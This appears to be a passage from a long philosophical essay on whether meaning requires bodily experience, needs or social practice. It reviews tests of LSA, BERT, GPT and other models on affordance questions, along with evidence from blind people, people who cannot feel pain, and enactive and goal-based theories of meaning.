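Glenberg and Robertson tested their account against Latent Semantic Analysis (LSA), a statistical model that Thomas Landauer and Susan Dumais described in 1997. LSA starts with a table of how often each word occurs in each of thousands of texts. It then compresses each word's row into a few hundred numbers, so that words from similar texts have similar sets of numbers. Landauer and Dumais thought people might learn most of what words refer to in much the same way, from experience with words alone.

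To compare two words, LSA multiplies the matching numbers in their lists, adds the products, and divides the total by the length of each list. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the total is 12 + 12 = 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Unrelated words score close to 0. LSA represents a sentence by averaging the lists for its words.

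In the first experiment, 24 students read 18 short scenarios. In one, Marissa forgot to bring her pillow on a camping trip, so she fills an old sweater with leaves, water or clothes, depending on the version. The students rated how much sense each version made, from 1 (virtual nonsense) to 7 (completely sensible). The researchers chose the wording so that the leaves and water versions had almost the same LSA scores. The averages below cover all 18 scenarios and include only the students who rated sense first.

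| Type of object, with an example | LSA similarity of sentence to setting | LSA similarity of key words | Students' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works and is closely associated (clothes) | 0.43 | 0.25 | 6.10 |
| Works but is not closely associated (leaves) | 0.42 | 0.06 | 4.32 |
| Does not work (water) | 0.43 | 0.06 | 1.31 |

The students also rated how easily they could imagine each event. For each type of sentence, these ratings had a correlation of at least 0.90 with their judgements of how much sense the sentences made. The LSA scores did not reliably predict those judgements.

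The second experiment, with 40 students and 17 new scenarios, used each object in both a sensible and a strange action, which ruled out the possibility that leaves are just a more sensible kind of thing than water. In one scenario, Kate either reached up with a broom to get gum off a tile or knelt to scrape beer stains off it. Reaching up was sensible for a ceiling tile and strange for a floor tile, and kneeling was the reverse. The students again told the sensible actions from the strange ones easily, with average ratings of 5.34 and 2.25 when they judged sense first.

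The third experiment used nouns as verbs. In one story, Lori's new table has one leg that is too short, and she notices some hardcover books in the corner. The story ends, "She booked the leg." In another version, she bangs her leg while looking for a textbook, and the last sentence is the same. The two versions had about the same LSA coherence score. "Book" is already a verb, but it usually means something else. For sentences with verbs of this kind, 96% of the students' paraphrases matched the intended meaning when the story made the action useful, compared with 13% when it didn't. The students used what they knew about books and tables to give a familiar word a new meaning.

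These results are strong evidence against LSA as a complete theory of how people understand sentences, but weaker evidence against learning from text in general. Because LSA averages its word lists, it gives "The customer ate the hamburger" and "The hamburger ate the customer" the same representation. A text-trained model that kept track of word order might do better. Glenberg and Robertson also extended their conclusion to a related model called HAL, although their similarity scores came from LSA. Burgess (2000) disputed this conclusion in *Theory and operational definitions in computational memory models*. *High-Dimensional Memory Models* goes further, calling such models a first approximation to an embodied theory and a better place to start than theories that leave their representations and processes unspecified. That is a fair complaint about meshing, since Glenberg and Robertson compared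 a working program with a verbal description of what people do.

The experiments also don't show that the students relied on simulated seeing and moving. A student might reject the sweater full of water because she knows that water leaks through wool, whatever form that knowledge takes in her head. The embodied account predicts the strong link with imagining, but people may also find an event easy to imagine because they have already understood it.

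### The hamburger bun and the paper wrapper

Twenty-two years later, Jones, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances*, gave the same 18 scenarios to the neural language models BERT, RoBERTa and the much larger GPT-3. They explain why the test should be hard for a system trained only on text. Anyone who has handled a golf club and a ham sandwich knows which would work better for chiseling ice off a windshield, but few people have tried either or written about it.

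The main measure was surprisal, which is higher when a model gives a word a lower probability. In one scenario, Erik has been wading in a lake and dries his feet with either his shirt or his glasses. A model that has learned which object can dry feet should give "glasses" the higher surprisal. Across the scenarios, GPT-3 gave significantly higher surprisal to objects that wouldn't work, while BERT and RoBERTa showed no significant difference.

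The researchers then compared the models with ratings from 123 students. GPT-3's surprisal scores explained about 13% of the variation in the ratings of workable and unworkable actions. Whether an action was workable explained about 34%. GPT-3 had therefore learned something about affordances from text, which Glenberg and Robertson's conclusion had seemed to rule out, but its scores accounted for only around a third of the effect in people.

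In The Conversation, Glenberg and Jones ask whether a paper sandwich wrapper or a hamburger bun would be better for covering your hair at work in a fast-food restaurant. GPT-3 wrongly chose the bun. Most people choose the wrapper, which folds and is about the right size for a head. A bun is also a hairstyle, so the model may have relied on an association between "bun" and "hair". That is only a guess, but it would be the kind of mistake that Glenberg's account predicts for a system that has words but has never handled objects. GPT-3 also chose a stone over a paper map for fanning coals, and a hairpin over a warm thermos for smoothing a skirt.

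Jones and colleagues were cautious about what caused the gap. The models had no bodies, but they may also have lacked an ability to reason in steps or a place to hold intermediate results. Larger models might close the gap without having bodies. The researchers also cite a 2012 study by Johns and Jones, who added people's descriptions of what objects are like to a word-based model. The model then ranked these same scenarios in the order people do. So the missing information may well have been perceptual, but people's descriptions were enough to supply it.

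### What newer models do

GPT-4, the successor to GPT-3, answered all three questions correctly. Glenberg and Jones suggest that its training data may have included the questions, or that its greater size or training on images may have helped. In their view, it got another question wrong when it chose a cup with the bottom cut off over a lightbulb with the bottom cut off as a container for water. That question is a little unfair, because it isn't obvious which end of a lightbulb is the bottom. The original scenarios have been in print since 2000, so they are a poor test of newer models.

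Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, wrote 20 new, similar questions. In each, the usual tool for a job is missing and four other objects are available. For instance, someone who has to carry water without a glass can choose a plate, a fork, a swimming cap or something irrelevant. The plate and fork are associated with glasses, but the swimming cap is the correct answer. GPT-3.5 usually got this question wrong, and in one reply the reason given was that a cap is for keeping water out. GPT-4o got it right every time when the researchers instructed it to assess each object before choosing, and its reasoning was that an upside-down cap makes a container. With that instruction, GPT-4o answered 85% of all the questions correctly, less than one percentage point below the average for 100 people in the United Kingdom.

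A second experiment, with 296 people, added five more wrong objects to each question. Accuracy fell to 79% for people and 71% for GPT-4o, compared with 11% for guessing. Showing the original four objects as pictures hardly changed accuracy for people or GPT-4o, but it lowered the accuracy of another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 75% to 47%. GPT-4o was trained on images as well as text, so its scores don't show what a model can learn from text alone.

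When asked how to cut a cucumber into cubes without a knife, people chose the ruler 80% of the time. Both GPT models did badly on this question, usually choosing a peeler, with the explanation that a ruler isn't sharp enough. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that it may be hard to learn how little sharpness a cucumber requires without having cut one. This is a good candidate for knowledge that comes from physical experience, but it is one question out of 20, and a sentence in a cookery blog could teach the same thing.

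A harder test hides the object's name. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AFFORDANCE20Q*, argue that a model told that an object is a knife can recall that knives cut without considering sharpness. In their game, the player sees eight possible uses, only one of which fits a hidden object, and can ask up to 20 yes-or-no questions about the object's material, shape, size and surface before guessing the use. The researchers prepared 1,009 games with 454 objects and tested 15 language models. Five people, who played about a third of the games, succeeded 64.2% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, managed 45.9%, and GPT-5 managed 35.5%. A random guess would be right one time in eight. When the researchers turned a sample of 295 games into multiple-choice questions that named the object, the models they tried scored between 55% and 76%.

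The details of the study don't support the conclusion that the models know what people have written about knives and nothing about sharpness. When the researchers changed an object's properties, for example by making a blade soft and flexible, the models rarely chose the use that would have suited the normal object. Four models were shown their own questions and answers from games they had won, and they could name the object less than 10% of the time, so they had not usually won by identifying it. Much of the difficulty lay in asking useful questions, and after about the fifth question the answers hardly narrowed the choice. The models did worst on uses that depend on several properties at once. They were right about half the time when the answer was that an object conducts heat, which usually follows from its being metal, but only 3.8% of the time when the answer was that it sinks in water.

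The gap was real for the models that Jiang and colleagues tested, but it may have changed with newer ones. It doesn't seem to come simply from a lack of hands, since a person can also fail to think of the right question about an object she has handled for years. Kennington raises a different doubt about such tests. To him, a glass of water means that he can quench his thirst, and he asks whether a model that has learned what people do with objects has thereby learned what the objects mean to them.

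### What happens in people

Even if language models can work out that a wrapper makes a better hat than a bun, people may do it differently. In the study by Gjerde and colleagues, 65% of the human participants said they had solved the problems by visualising, 23% by reasoning about the objects' properties and 12% by intuition. People's reports of how they think aren't very reliable, but researchers have other ways to look for simulation.

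One way to test this is to measure how quickly people respond to pictures. People read that a man hammered a nail into the wall, then see a picture of a nail and say whether the sentence mentioned the pictured object. They generally respond faster if the pictured nail is horizontal, or if it is vertical when the sentence says the nail was hammered into the floor, although neither sentence states the nail's direction. Trott, who describes this research, replicated a 2006 study of this kind on implied shape and orientation. Brain imaging provides similar evidence. In a 2004 study, reading "pick", "kick" and "lick" produced brain activity broadly similar to that seen when people moved the corresponding part of the body.

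However, several laboratories jointly tried and failed to replicate a well-known finding that people respond faster when their hand moves in the direction a sentence describes. Trott also knows of no evidence that readers simulate smells, and one attempt to find some failed. So there is reasonable support for the claim that someone reading about a hamburger re-creates something of its shape, but not for the claim that she re-creates the smell of frying.

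Even reliable activity of this kind might be a by-product of understanding. A reader might understand "kick" first and only then activate some of the brain systems she uses for kicking. Reaction times and brain scans can't easily rule this out. To test it, researchers need to interfere with the systems for perceiving or moving and see whether understanding suffers.

Trott describes three attempts:

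- A 2003 study compared patients with damage to different parts of the brain. Those with movement problems were less accurate with action verbs, and those with visual problems were less accurate with nouns for things people mainly know by sight, such as "tree".
- A 2005 study applied magnetic pulses to the areas that control the arms or the legs. Pulses to the arm area led to faster responses to arm words than to leg words, and pulses to the leg area had the opposite effect.
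- Shebani and Pulvermüller (2013) had people tap with their hands or feet while remembering words. Tapping with the hands mainly disrupted memory for words about arm actions, and tapping with the feet mainly disrupted memory for words about leg actions.

These results are hard to explain if the movement areas play no part in processing words. But the tasks in the first two studies only required people to decide whether a string of letters was a word, which takes much less than understanding a sentence. The magnetic pulses made some responses faster, so they can't show that people need those areas to understand. The tapping experiment measured memory rather than understanding. None of the studies found a person who had lost the use of her legs and no longer knew what "kick" meant, the sort of result we would expect if a strong version of the embodied account were true.

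Many words would be hard for a strong version to explain even if the experiments had come out better. It is hard to say what somebody would simulate for "chance" or "maybe". The "no" in "Can I get a hamburger, no onions?" is also a problem. A mental picture of a hamburger without onions is also a picture of a hamburger without pineapple, so the picture alone can't show that the customer is excluding onions. Some supporters of the embodied account reply that people understand abstract ideas through physical metaphors, such as Christmas approaching. This works better for time than for "no". A mixed account, in which people rely more on perception for "hamburger" and more on language for "maybe", fits the evidence better.

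### Colour without sight

People can use words to tell each other about what they detect with any of their senses. According to *embodied cognition and linguistic comprehension* (2020), this has led many to think that language encodes information in a form that isn't tied to one sense. A customer who smells a hamburger can talk about it with another who sees it. People blind from birth provide a stronger test, because they use words for things they have never perceived.

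The philosopher John Locke thought that blind people could not understand colour words. Trott, in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, describes studies that suggest Locke was largely wrong. Since the 1980s, researchers have found that blind people's judgements of which colours are alike often resemble those of sighted people, although they vary more. In a 2021 study, Judy Kim and colleagues asked blind and sighted participants for the common colour of various things, and how likely two things of the same kind were to match. Sighted participants agreed with one another more about the colour of each thing. But both groups were equally good at judging that two bananas or two fire trucks are more likely to match than two pairs of trousers, and they gave similar reasons. They said that bananas have their colour by nature, while people choose a fire truck's colour so that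 others will see it.

Some mistakes were sensible too. Almost all sighted participants explained that polar bears are white for camouflage in the snow. Some blind participants thought the bears were black and explained that this would help them absorb heat. They were wrong about the colour, but they clearly understood that an animal's colour can affect its survival. Kim and her colleague Marina Bedny think that blind people use general theories of how nature and human purposes work to draw conclusions from what others tell them. They contrast this with text-analysis programs, which in their view only pick up patterns in how words occur. That contrast is harder to draw with newer models that can explain why a swimming cap will hold water.

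These findings are hard to explain on strong embodied accounts, because a blind person can't reactivate an experience of red that she never had. A supporter can answer that she lacks the part of the meaning of "red" that concerns what red looks like. That may be so, but she can still use the word, reason about it and correct other people's mistakes with it, which most people would call understanding.

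Sighted people with aphantasia can't form mental images at will, but they understand language perfectly well. This is weaker evidence, because the reactivations Barsalou describes are mostly unconscious and might still occur in these people. Trott doesn't know of research that settles whether they do.

Neither group has learned language from text alone. A person born blind has touched bananas, heard fire trucks and talked with sighted people. The evidence shows that understanding a word doesn't always require the sense that seems most relevant to it, but not that someone could understand words without any senses at all.

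### The person who has never eaten a hamburger

Suppose a man grew up in a place with no hamburgers. He has eaten bread, fried meat and sandwiches all his life. A friend tells him that a hamburger is a flat, round piece of minced beef, cooked and served hot in a split bun, and that people eat it with their hands. He goes to a burger bar and orders one.

He will do very well. He can pick out the hamburgers on other people's trays. He will expect his to be soft enough to bite and probably greasy. He knows that it needs two hands and that a cubic yard of plastic would spoil it. If his friend calls a hot dog a hamburger, he can correct her. He can't imagine the exact taste, or tell whether a soya burger tastes like a real hamburger, but he understands that question and knows he could answer it by eating both.

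When he takes his first bite, he might say, "So that's what a hamburger tastes like." It would be odd for him to say, "So that's what 'hamburger' means," because he was missing an experience of hamburgers, not the meaning of the word. A child who calls every sandwich a hamburger does have the meaning wrong, and no amount of eating would correct her unless somebody also told her which sandwiches the word covers.

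Someone who thinks meaning consists of reactivated experience could object that the man's meaning is incomplete. Glenberg and Robertson come close to this view when they explain why their students found workable but unusual actions less sensible than familiar ones. In one scenario, a man covers his face with a newspaper against an icy wind. They suggest that a reader who has seen newspapers tear in the wind will find the sentence harder to understand than other readers do. This is a reasonable explanation of why people's ratings differ, but as an account of what words mean, it makes meaning vary too much from person to person. Two regular customers will have different memories of hamburgers, especially if one of them once got food poisoning, so they would mean different things by the word. Yet they can order for each other without trouble. If the theory sets aside these personal differences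 and keeps only what all competent speakers share, the man who has never eaten a hamburger seems to have that already.

So the case counts against the claim that understanding "hamburger" requires experience of hamburgers, but not against the more moderate claim that it requires experience of something. Every part of the friend's description refers to things the man has experienced. He has torn bread, chewed meat and burned his fingers on hot food, and he can combine these experiences much as Harnad's reader combines "horse" and "stripes" to get "zebra". On the moderate view, he understands the description because he has eaten other food.

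Whether that is right depends on what his past meals contribute to his understanding. They may supply sensations that he re-creates whenever he hears "greasy" or "chewy", or they may be how he learned facts, such as that bread compresses and hot fat runs. If the facts are enough, his understanding does not require the meals, because he could have learned the same facts in another way. The blind participants are the best evidence for the second possibility. Unlike the man, who has tasted food much like a hamburger, they had never seen anything like red, yet they learned a great deal about colour from what people told them.

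A closer test for food would involve people who have relied on feeding tubes since infancy and have never eaten by mouth. Researchers could ask them questions like those Kim and colleagues asked about colour, such as whether two hamburgers are more likely to taste alike than two soups, and why. Good answers would suggest that even a history of eating isn't necessary for understanding the word. But these people would still have held food, smelled it and watched their families eat. A person who lacks one kind of experience always has others that might make the description intelligible, while a text-only system has none of them.

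## Does it matter that the customer is hungry?

The woman in the burger bar remembers bread and meat, but she also hasn't eaten for six hours and wants lunch. A text-only system can describe hunger in detail, but it has never needed a meal. According to the motivational claim, this difference is why words mean something to her but not to the system.

People who think the customer's hunger matters have different reasons. Some think hunger is part of the meaning of food words. Others think more broadly that a speaker must have goals to mean anything by an utterance, whether she is ordering lunch or buying a train ticket. The most demanding view is that only a being that can fail to survive has anything at stake. On that view, a machine could pursue goals and still not mean anything by what it said.

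### Sensations inside the body

People feel hunger, like thirst, fatigue and a racing heart, through interoception, the sense of the body's internal state. Psychologists who studied how the senses contribute to word meaning usually considered only sight, hearing, touch, taste and smell. In 2018, Louise Connell, Dermot Lynott and Briony Banks tried to fill this gap using ratings of more than 32,000 words. People had rated how strongly they experienced what each word names through each of those five senses and through sensations inside the body.

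Internal sensations mattered more for abstract words than for concrete ones, and most of all for words about emotions such as fear and sadness. The psychologists gave "hungry" as an example of a word with a strong internal component. Adding the internal ratings to those for the five senses also improved predictions of how well people recognised written words. Researchers have begun to test language models on internal sensations, or interoception, too. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, by Yang, Wang and colleagues, includes them alongside the five senses in a set of more than 1,700 questions.

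The ratings show that people connect certain words with certain sensations, but not that the sensations are part of what the words mean. Many people would connect "dentist" with fear, but a patient who feels no fear still understands the word. It would be surprising if people didn't associate "hungry" with a bodily state, since it names one, but "hamburger" names a kind of food, which people eat out of hunger, boredom or politeness.

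### Lunch for someone else

Suppose the woman is stuck in a meeting and her colleague Omar, who has just eaten, goes to the burger bar for her. He says what she would have said, "Can I get a hamburger, no onions?" If the cashier hands him a fish sandwich, she has made the same mistake she would have made with a hungry customer. The cashier doesn't need to know whether Omar is hungry to understand his order.

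The same is true of the word "hungry". A child who is full may say "I'm hungry" to put off going to bed. This is a lie only because the word means the same thing as when a hungry child says it. So a speaker's hunger at the time isn't part of the meaning of either word.

Someone could reply that Omar and the child understand because they have both been hungry on other days. Testing this would require people who have never been hungry, and they are hard to find. A few people are born unable to feel pain, though, which makes them a closer parallel to blind people who talk about colour. In 2006, the neurologist Nicolas Danziger and his colleagues asked 12 of them how much situations described in words would hurt. Their answers were much like those of people who feel pain. But when they watched videos of painful accidents that didn't show the victims' reactions, they gave lower and more variable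 ratings than other people did.

Not feeling pain evidently affected how these people judged an accident they were watching, but it had little effect on what they knew about the word "pain". Someone who had never been hungry could probably learn "hungry" about as well, and "hamburger" even more easily. But like the blind participants, the people in Danziger's study had other bodily sensations and a lifetime of conversation to learn from.

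Omar is not a counterexample to the broader claim about goals. He isn't hungry, but he wants to bring his colleague the lunch she asked for, and he will take the hamburger back if it has onions.

### Saying something because you want something

According to the claim about goals, a language model's sentences have a meaning in English, but the model doesn't mean anything by them. Similarly, if the wind happened to blow the words "no onions" into the sand on a beach, the words would have their usual meaning, but nobody would have asked for anything.

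Lake and Murphy argued for a difference of this kind in *Word Meaning in Minds and Machines* (2021). Compared with people, they argued, the language models of the time relied too much on patterns in text and were too weakly connected to the desires, goals and beliefs that people use words to express. On their account, a word points to a concept, which is part of a network of everything the person knows about such things. In one of their examples, Marjorie tells Todd that she can't come to a reception because of Fred. Todd is puzzled until she adds that Fred is her dog. He can then work out that Fred needs feeding and letting out, and that Marjorie means to go home and do it.

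In another example, someone at a family dinner says, "That knife is dirty." She doesn't say she wants a clean one, but a listener may fetch one. We would explain her remark by what she saw on the table, what she wanted, and perhaps what she expected the listener to do. If a language model produced the same sentence, we would explain it by the preceding text and the probabilities the model computed from it.

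This difference affects how the two behave. If a model that only continues text is given the words "I've been a vegetarian for years. Can I get a", it will probably continue with "veggie burger". If someone changes the first sentence to "I love beef", it will probably continue with "hamburger". The woman's order would also change if she became a vegetarian, but not because somebody had edited the sentence before it.

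Lake and Murphy were asking whether language models were good theories of how people represent meaning, and they accepted that a system can translate or summarise very well without being one. Their criticism applied to the models of 2021, and they thought future systems could have a more human-like basis for word meaning.

Developers have since trained many systems to complete tasks as well as to continue text. Suppose the woman asks such a program to order her lunch through a restaurant's website. If hamburgers have sold out, the program tries another restaurant. If the confirmation page lists onions, it goes back and removes them. To explain why it typed "no onions", we can now mention the result it was working towards, which is a goal at least in the sense that the program changes what it does until it gets that result.

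Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, don't think that goals drive current models in the way they drive people. They note that a model usually responds as its prompt or its developer's instructions direct, and that models which reason before answering work towards fixed goals, often with checkable answers. All of this is true of the lunch-ordering program. But Omar was also following an instruction, and nobody would say that this stopped him from meaning what he said. Unlike the program, Omar wants many other things. He may cut the errand short because he has a train to catch, or refuse to go because it is raining. If a speaker can mean his words only when his goal has to compete with other concerns of his own, then the program doesn't mean its words. It isn't obvious why that should be a requirement, since single-minded people also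 mean what they say.

### A robot that feeds people

In *Machines of Meaning*, Nunes and Antunes (2024) say that an agent grounds a word when it experiences the situations in which the word is relevant and updates its picture of the world accordingly. The agent's goals determine what is relevant. People can ground "hunger" because they have digestive systems. A robot will never be hungry in the way a person is, they write, but it could ground the word if the word mattered to its goals, for example because its job was to feed hungry people.

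Over several months in a nursing home, such a robot might learn that a resident who says "I'm hungry" at eleven would like a snack to last her until lunch. It might also learn that another resident often says this just after a meal because he has forgotten eating it, and that a third, who is "hungry for news", isn't asking for food. The robot's use of the word would depend on its dealings with hungry people, and it could correct a new member of staff who misunderstood one of these residents.

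Nunes and Antunes concede that the robot would acquire the concept of hunger only in a behaviourist sense, from how hungry people behave. They conclude that grounding doesn't require first-hand experience, but they still think similar bodies are crucial for communication because they make people's experiences more or less uniform. A resident can tell a nurse that she is as hungry as she used to be after swimming, and the nurse will know roughly what she means. The robot would have to learn from other evidence how much food that means.

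Nunes and Antunes allow a machine's motivations to be either acquired or designed, but they insist that its designers must not supply the meanings of its words. Their example of what to avoid is Shakey, a robot from around 1970 that could model its surroundings, interpret sentences and carry out plans. Shakey had sensors and motors, but its programmers had worked out for it how words were related to the world. The best reason for letting designers supply goals but not meanings is probably that nobody chooses their basic needs. The woman didn't decide to be a creature that gets hungry, but that doesn't make her hunger someone else's.

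The argument won't persuade anyone who thinks that feeling hungry is essential to the meaning of "hunger". Nunes and Antunes define grounding in terms of what is relevant to an agent's goals, which almost directly implies that a robot with the right goal can ground the word. The nursing home example is more convincing than the definition, because it is hard to say what the robot would get wrong about the word. It is easier to say what the robot would lack as a companion, because if every resident stopped eating, it would register that it had failed at its task but might not mind.

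### Not giving a damn

The philosopher John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". His point was about understanding language as well as about character. Many ordinary stories depend on shame, pride or loyalty, and he thought that following them takes more than knowing facts about how people behave. In his view, only a being that cares about who it is, as something that lasts over time, can care about guilt, self-respect or death, and only such a being can really read.

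Haugeland's claim is about caring, and he didn't say that caring has to start with hunger. Birhane and McGann (2024) connect caring to hunger in *Large Models of What?*. They work in the enactive tradition of cognitive science, which treats thinking as something living creatures do to stay alive. A living body is always breaking down and survives only by acting, for example by finding food. Acting uses energy, which makes the creature hungry again. They call this condition precariousness, and they describe living as a continual effort to manage such tensions, each followed by another.

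They extend the idea to conversation. When two people do something together, their coordination can also break down, and they use language to prevent or repair this. The woman wants food and the cashier wants to keep the line moving. "Can I get a hamburger?" settles what to cook but leaves open whether she wants fries, so the cashier has to ask. Birhane and McGann stress that the biological and social levels affect each other. Hunger leads societies to organise the day around meals, and a society's mealtimes and dishes affect when people get hungry and what for.

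On this view, language is an activity and not a finished thing that someone could copy from a collection of texts. Its simplest example is something like an exchange with a baby who can't yet talk, rather than a short grammatical sentence. The exchange is clumsy, but it involves two vulnerable bodies responding to each other. Birhane and McGann conclude that language models lack embodiment, participation and precariousness, and that current designs probably can't have them. They illustrate the role of risk with "algospeak", the altered spellings and substitute words people use online to get past automated moderation. People who use it have something to lose if the software recognises what they are talking about.

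Birhane and McGann compare language models to aircraft. They write that an Airbus is an impressive machine, but nobody should expect it to explain how hummingbirds fly. The comparison is a good reason not to treat language models as models of people, but it gives little reason to deny that they understand language, because an Airbus does fly, even though it has no feathers and doesn't need nectar. To conclude that language models don't understand language, Birhane and McGann have to rely on their account of what language is. That account defines language as involving precariousness, so it can't be used to persuade someone who doubts that precariousness is necessary.

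A being can also care about something without being able to die. Homer's gods are immortal, but they have favourites and hold grudges. Readers still take Zeus's orders to be meaningful even though he can't starve. A supporter of the survival view might answer that we understand the gods only by imagining them as people. That may be true, but it doesn't show that a being like Zeus would have nothing at stake. Haugeland's claim fits this case better, since Zeus cares about who he is.

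### Weinberger on jam jars and death

David Weinberger, a Harvard researcher and former philosophy professor, defends the link between caring and a mortal body in a 2026 essay for the MIT Press Reader, taken from his book *Beautiful Particulars*. According to CafeF's *Biết suy luận lẫn ghi nhớ*, a Vietnamese article about the essay, Weinberger begins with John Searle's Chinese room. He thinks Searle showed that a computer's symbols get their meaning from outside the computer but didn't explain where meaning in people comes from. To explain that, he turns to the German philosopher Martin Heidegger.

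Heidegger observed in *Being and Time* (1927) that people encounter things in terms of what they are trying to do. An empty jam jar becomes a cup when the glasses have run out, and a flowerpot when someone needs one. People care about their plans because the plans can go wrong and because they themselves will die, perhaps today. Weinberger adds that this connection between risk and caring ultimately depends on having a living body. A chatbot can write about bodily feelings without having them. Weinberger's examples, according to Kiến Thức, another Vietnamese outlet, are hunger, which makes people look for food; pain, which makes them avoid danger; and fatigue, which makes them rest.

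Weinberger concludes that language models aren't conscious, and that the idea of a conscious one doesn't make sense. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that they don't understand "hamburger", because feeling and understanding a word are different things, and one can occur without the other. The jam jar example also shows less than it may seem to. GPT-4o had no use for water itself, but the question supplied a purpose, and the model could tell that an upside-down swimming cap would carry water.

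Weinberger could reply that purposes must eventually trace back to a need. The jar is for drinking from, people drink because they are thirsty, and they get thirsty because they have to stay alive. If nobody had ever needed a drink, there would be no cups and no questions about them. This seems right, but it requires only that somebody has the need. Omar is ordering to satisfy his colleague's hunger, not his own, and he still means what he says at the till. He has needs of his own, so his case doesn't prove that a speaker with no needs could do the same, but it does show that a speaker can mean a particular word without having the need behind it.

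### Thirst and a figure made of dots

Kadambi and colleagues argue in a 2026 proposal in the journal *Neuron* that engineers should try to give machines needs of their own. McNulty (2026), in *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world*, describes them as a team of neuroscientists led from the University of Southern California. One of the senior researchers works at Google DeepMind, which also supported the project.

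The proposal distinguishes two kinds of embodiment. External embodiment is interacting with the world, as a robot does when it opens a cabinet. Internal embodiment is continuously tracking one's own internal state, as people do when they sense hunger and eat. Kadambi and colleagues say that nearly all research on embodied AI has dealt with the external kind. They also think signals from inside the body are more than an additional sense. What a person sees can vary enormously without harming her, but her temperature and blood sugar have to stay within narrow limits, so her body must both detect and control them.

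Their main demonstration uses a point-light display, in which about a dozen dots mark the joints of a human body. Such displays usually move, but the researchers showed the models a still image. Gemini 2.0 described it as a constellation, while later versions were much better at recognising a body. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro all had trouble when the researchers turned the image 20 degrees. Kadambi and colleagues also cite a separate study, with moving figures, in which models did far worse than people.

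A few models' answers about one image can't show how often such models fail, and Kadambi and colleagues expect more training and better designs to fix these problems. Even if models failed reliably, that would reveal little about internal states. Seeing a person in the dots might draw on experience of moving one's own limbs, but it has no clear connection with hunger or thirst, and hungry viewers see the figure as easily as well-fed ones. UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual ‘body’* attributes people's success to a lifetime of bodily experience, but it also mentions that newborns, who have had very little time to gain such experience, can recognise the figure.

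The demonstration is therefore evidence about vision, and perhaps about movement, but the argument for internal states needs separate support. Kadambi and colleagues propose tests that would address it more directly. In one, a model would control an agent whose energy and temperature rise and fall, and would have to keep them steady by resting or finding food, even when this interfered with its assigned task. In another, one agent's internal state would affect another's, and researchers would see whether the agents helped each other. Kadambi and colleagues cite earlier work in which simulated agents helped each other only when their internal states were linked. But Omar fetches lunch without sharing his colleague's hunger, so people evidently have other reasons to help.

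### Would a low battery do?

The internal variables that Kadambi and colleagues propose could track a system's uncertainty or processing load, as UCLA Health explains, and don't have to copy human biology. This raises the question of whether a speaker has to feel hunger or only needs some internal quantity that it must keep within limits.

Suppose engineers give a delivery robot a number that falls as the robot moves and rises while it charges. When the number drops below 20, the robot puts charging ahead of its other tasks. The number then does much of what hunger does in people. It interrupts other activities, makes some objects more important than others, and can explain why the robot says "I need to stop first" when someone asks it to fetch a hamburger.

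People, too, sometimes say they need food, and mean it, without feeling hungry at that moment. Some people with diabetes no longer notice when their blood sugar is dangerously low, and rely on a monitor to warn them. A woman who looks at her monitor and says "I have to eat something now" may not feel hungry at all. But she could die if she ignored the reading, whereas the robot would only stop working.

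Supporters of the survival view will say that this is the difference that matters. In a simulated test, the programmers call one of the numbers "energy". They could call it "x" without changing what the program does, and they can restart the program when the number reaches zero. This is Harnad's problem again, because the need appears to exist only for the people interpreting the program. A real robot is a better case, since it stops when its battery is flat, whatever anyone calls the number. But someone can recharge it later, and it will carry on as before.

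Engineers could remove the backup copy and make the robot's memory erase itself permanently when the battery runs out. The robot could then fail to survive in a fairly literal sense. Yet it would be very odd if deleting a backup copy gave the robot's word "hamburger" its meaning. Birhane and McGann can avoid this result because by "precarious" they mean more than easy to destroy. The parts of a living body constantly decay, and the body's own activity holds them together, whereas the robot's parts would last just as well if it did nothing. But this comes close to restricting language to living things, and it leaves unexplained what metabolism would add to the robot's ability to ask for a hamburger and send back the wrong one.

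Need explains why a creature communicates, but not what makes one signal right and another wrong. Nunes and Antunes mention vervet monkeys, which are born able to make a fixed set of calls but don't know when to use them. They make mistakes at first and learn the correct uses by watching adults. They are vulnerable from birth, so they can't learn which call to give from vulnerability alone. Similarly, hunger explains why the woman orders, but it doesn't determine which words are correct, since she would be just as hungry if the English word for onions were "pickles".

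## What do queuing and polite phrasing have to do with meaning?

English speakers would correct a customer who asked for "no pickles" when she meant no onions. The social claim that meaning lies in shared practices builds on facts like this. But ordering a hamburger involves many kinds of standards, and only some could plausibly have anything to do with what "hamburger" means.

### One order, turn by turn

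Almost every step of the woman's order gives someone a right or an obligation, starting before she speaks. When she stands behind the last person in line, she gains the right to go before anyone who arrives later and accepts an obligation to let the people in front go first. If she steps out to take a phone call, she may lose her place. But if she asks the man behind her to keep it and he agrees, he has to let her back in.

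The cashier says, "Hi, what can I get you?" For the next minute, she should deal with this customer and not with someone shouting from the side. The customer should be ready to order. If she only now starts to read the menu, the people behind her have grounds to be annoyed.

She says, "Can I get a hamburger, no onions?" She is placing an order, though the sentence is grammatically a question. The same words might be a real question from a patient asking her surgeon what she can eat after an operation, or from a hotel guest asking at midnight whether the kitchen is still open. "Get" also has many meanings, as Making Science Public's *Polysemy, pragmatics and puppetry* (2026) notes in a discussion of how people build meaning together in conversation. The words are clear at the counter because the cashier has just asked for an order and her job is to take it.

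English also has a convention of making a request by asking whether the other person can carry it out. Searle explained in a 1975 article on indirect speech acts that this works because a request makes sense only if the other person can do what is asked. Only some wordings follow the convention. "Is it possible for me to obtain a hamburger?" asks nearly the same thing, but the cashier might wonder what the customer meant. The conventional question also keeps its literal meaning, so "Sorry, we've run out" both answers it and turns down the request.

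Hacker (2012), in *Two Conceptions of Language*, uses polite requests phrased as questions to argue against theories that explain the meaning of every sentence by what would make it true. These theories handle orders by splitting "Shut the door!" into a description, that the door is shut, and an instruction to make the description true. The same approach turns "Could you pass the salt, please?" into a question about someone's ability to pass the salt, which leaves out the request. A defender of these theories could answer, much as Katz did about the block of plastic, that the request belongs to a separate theory of how people use sentences.

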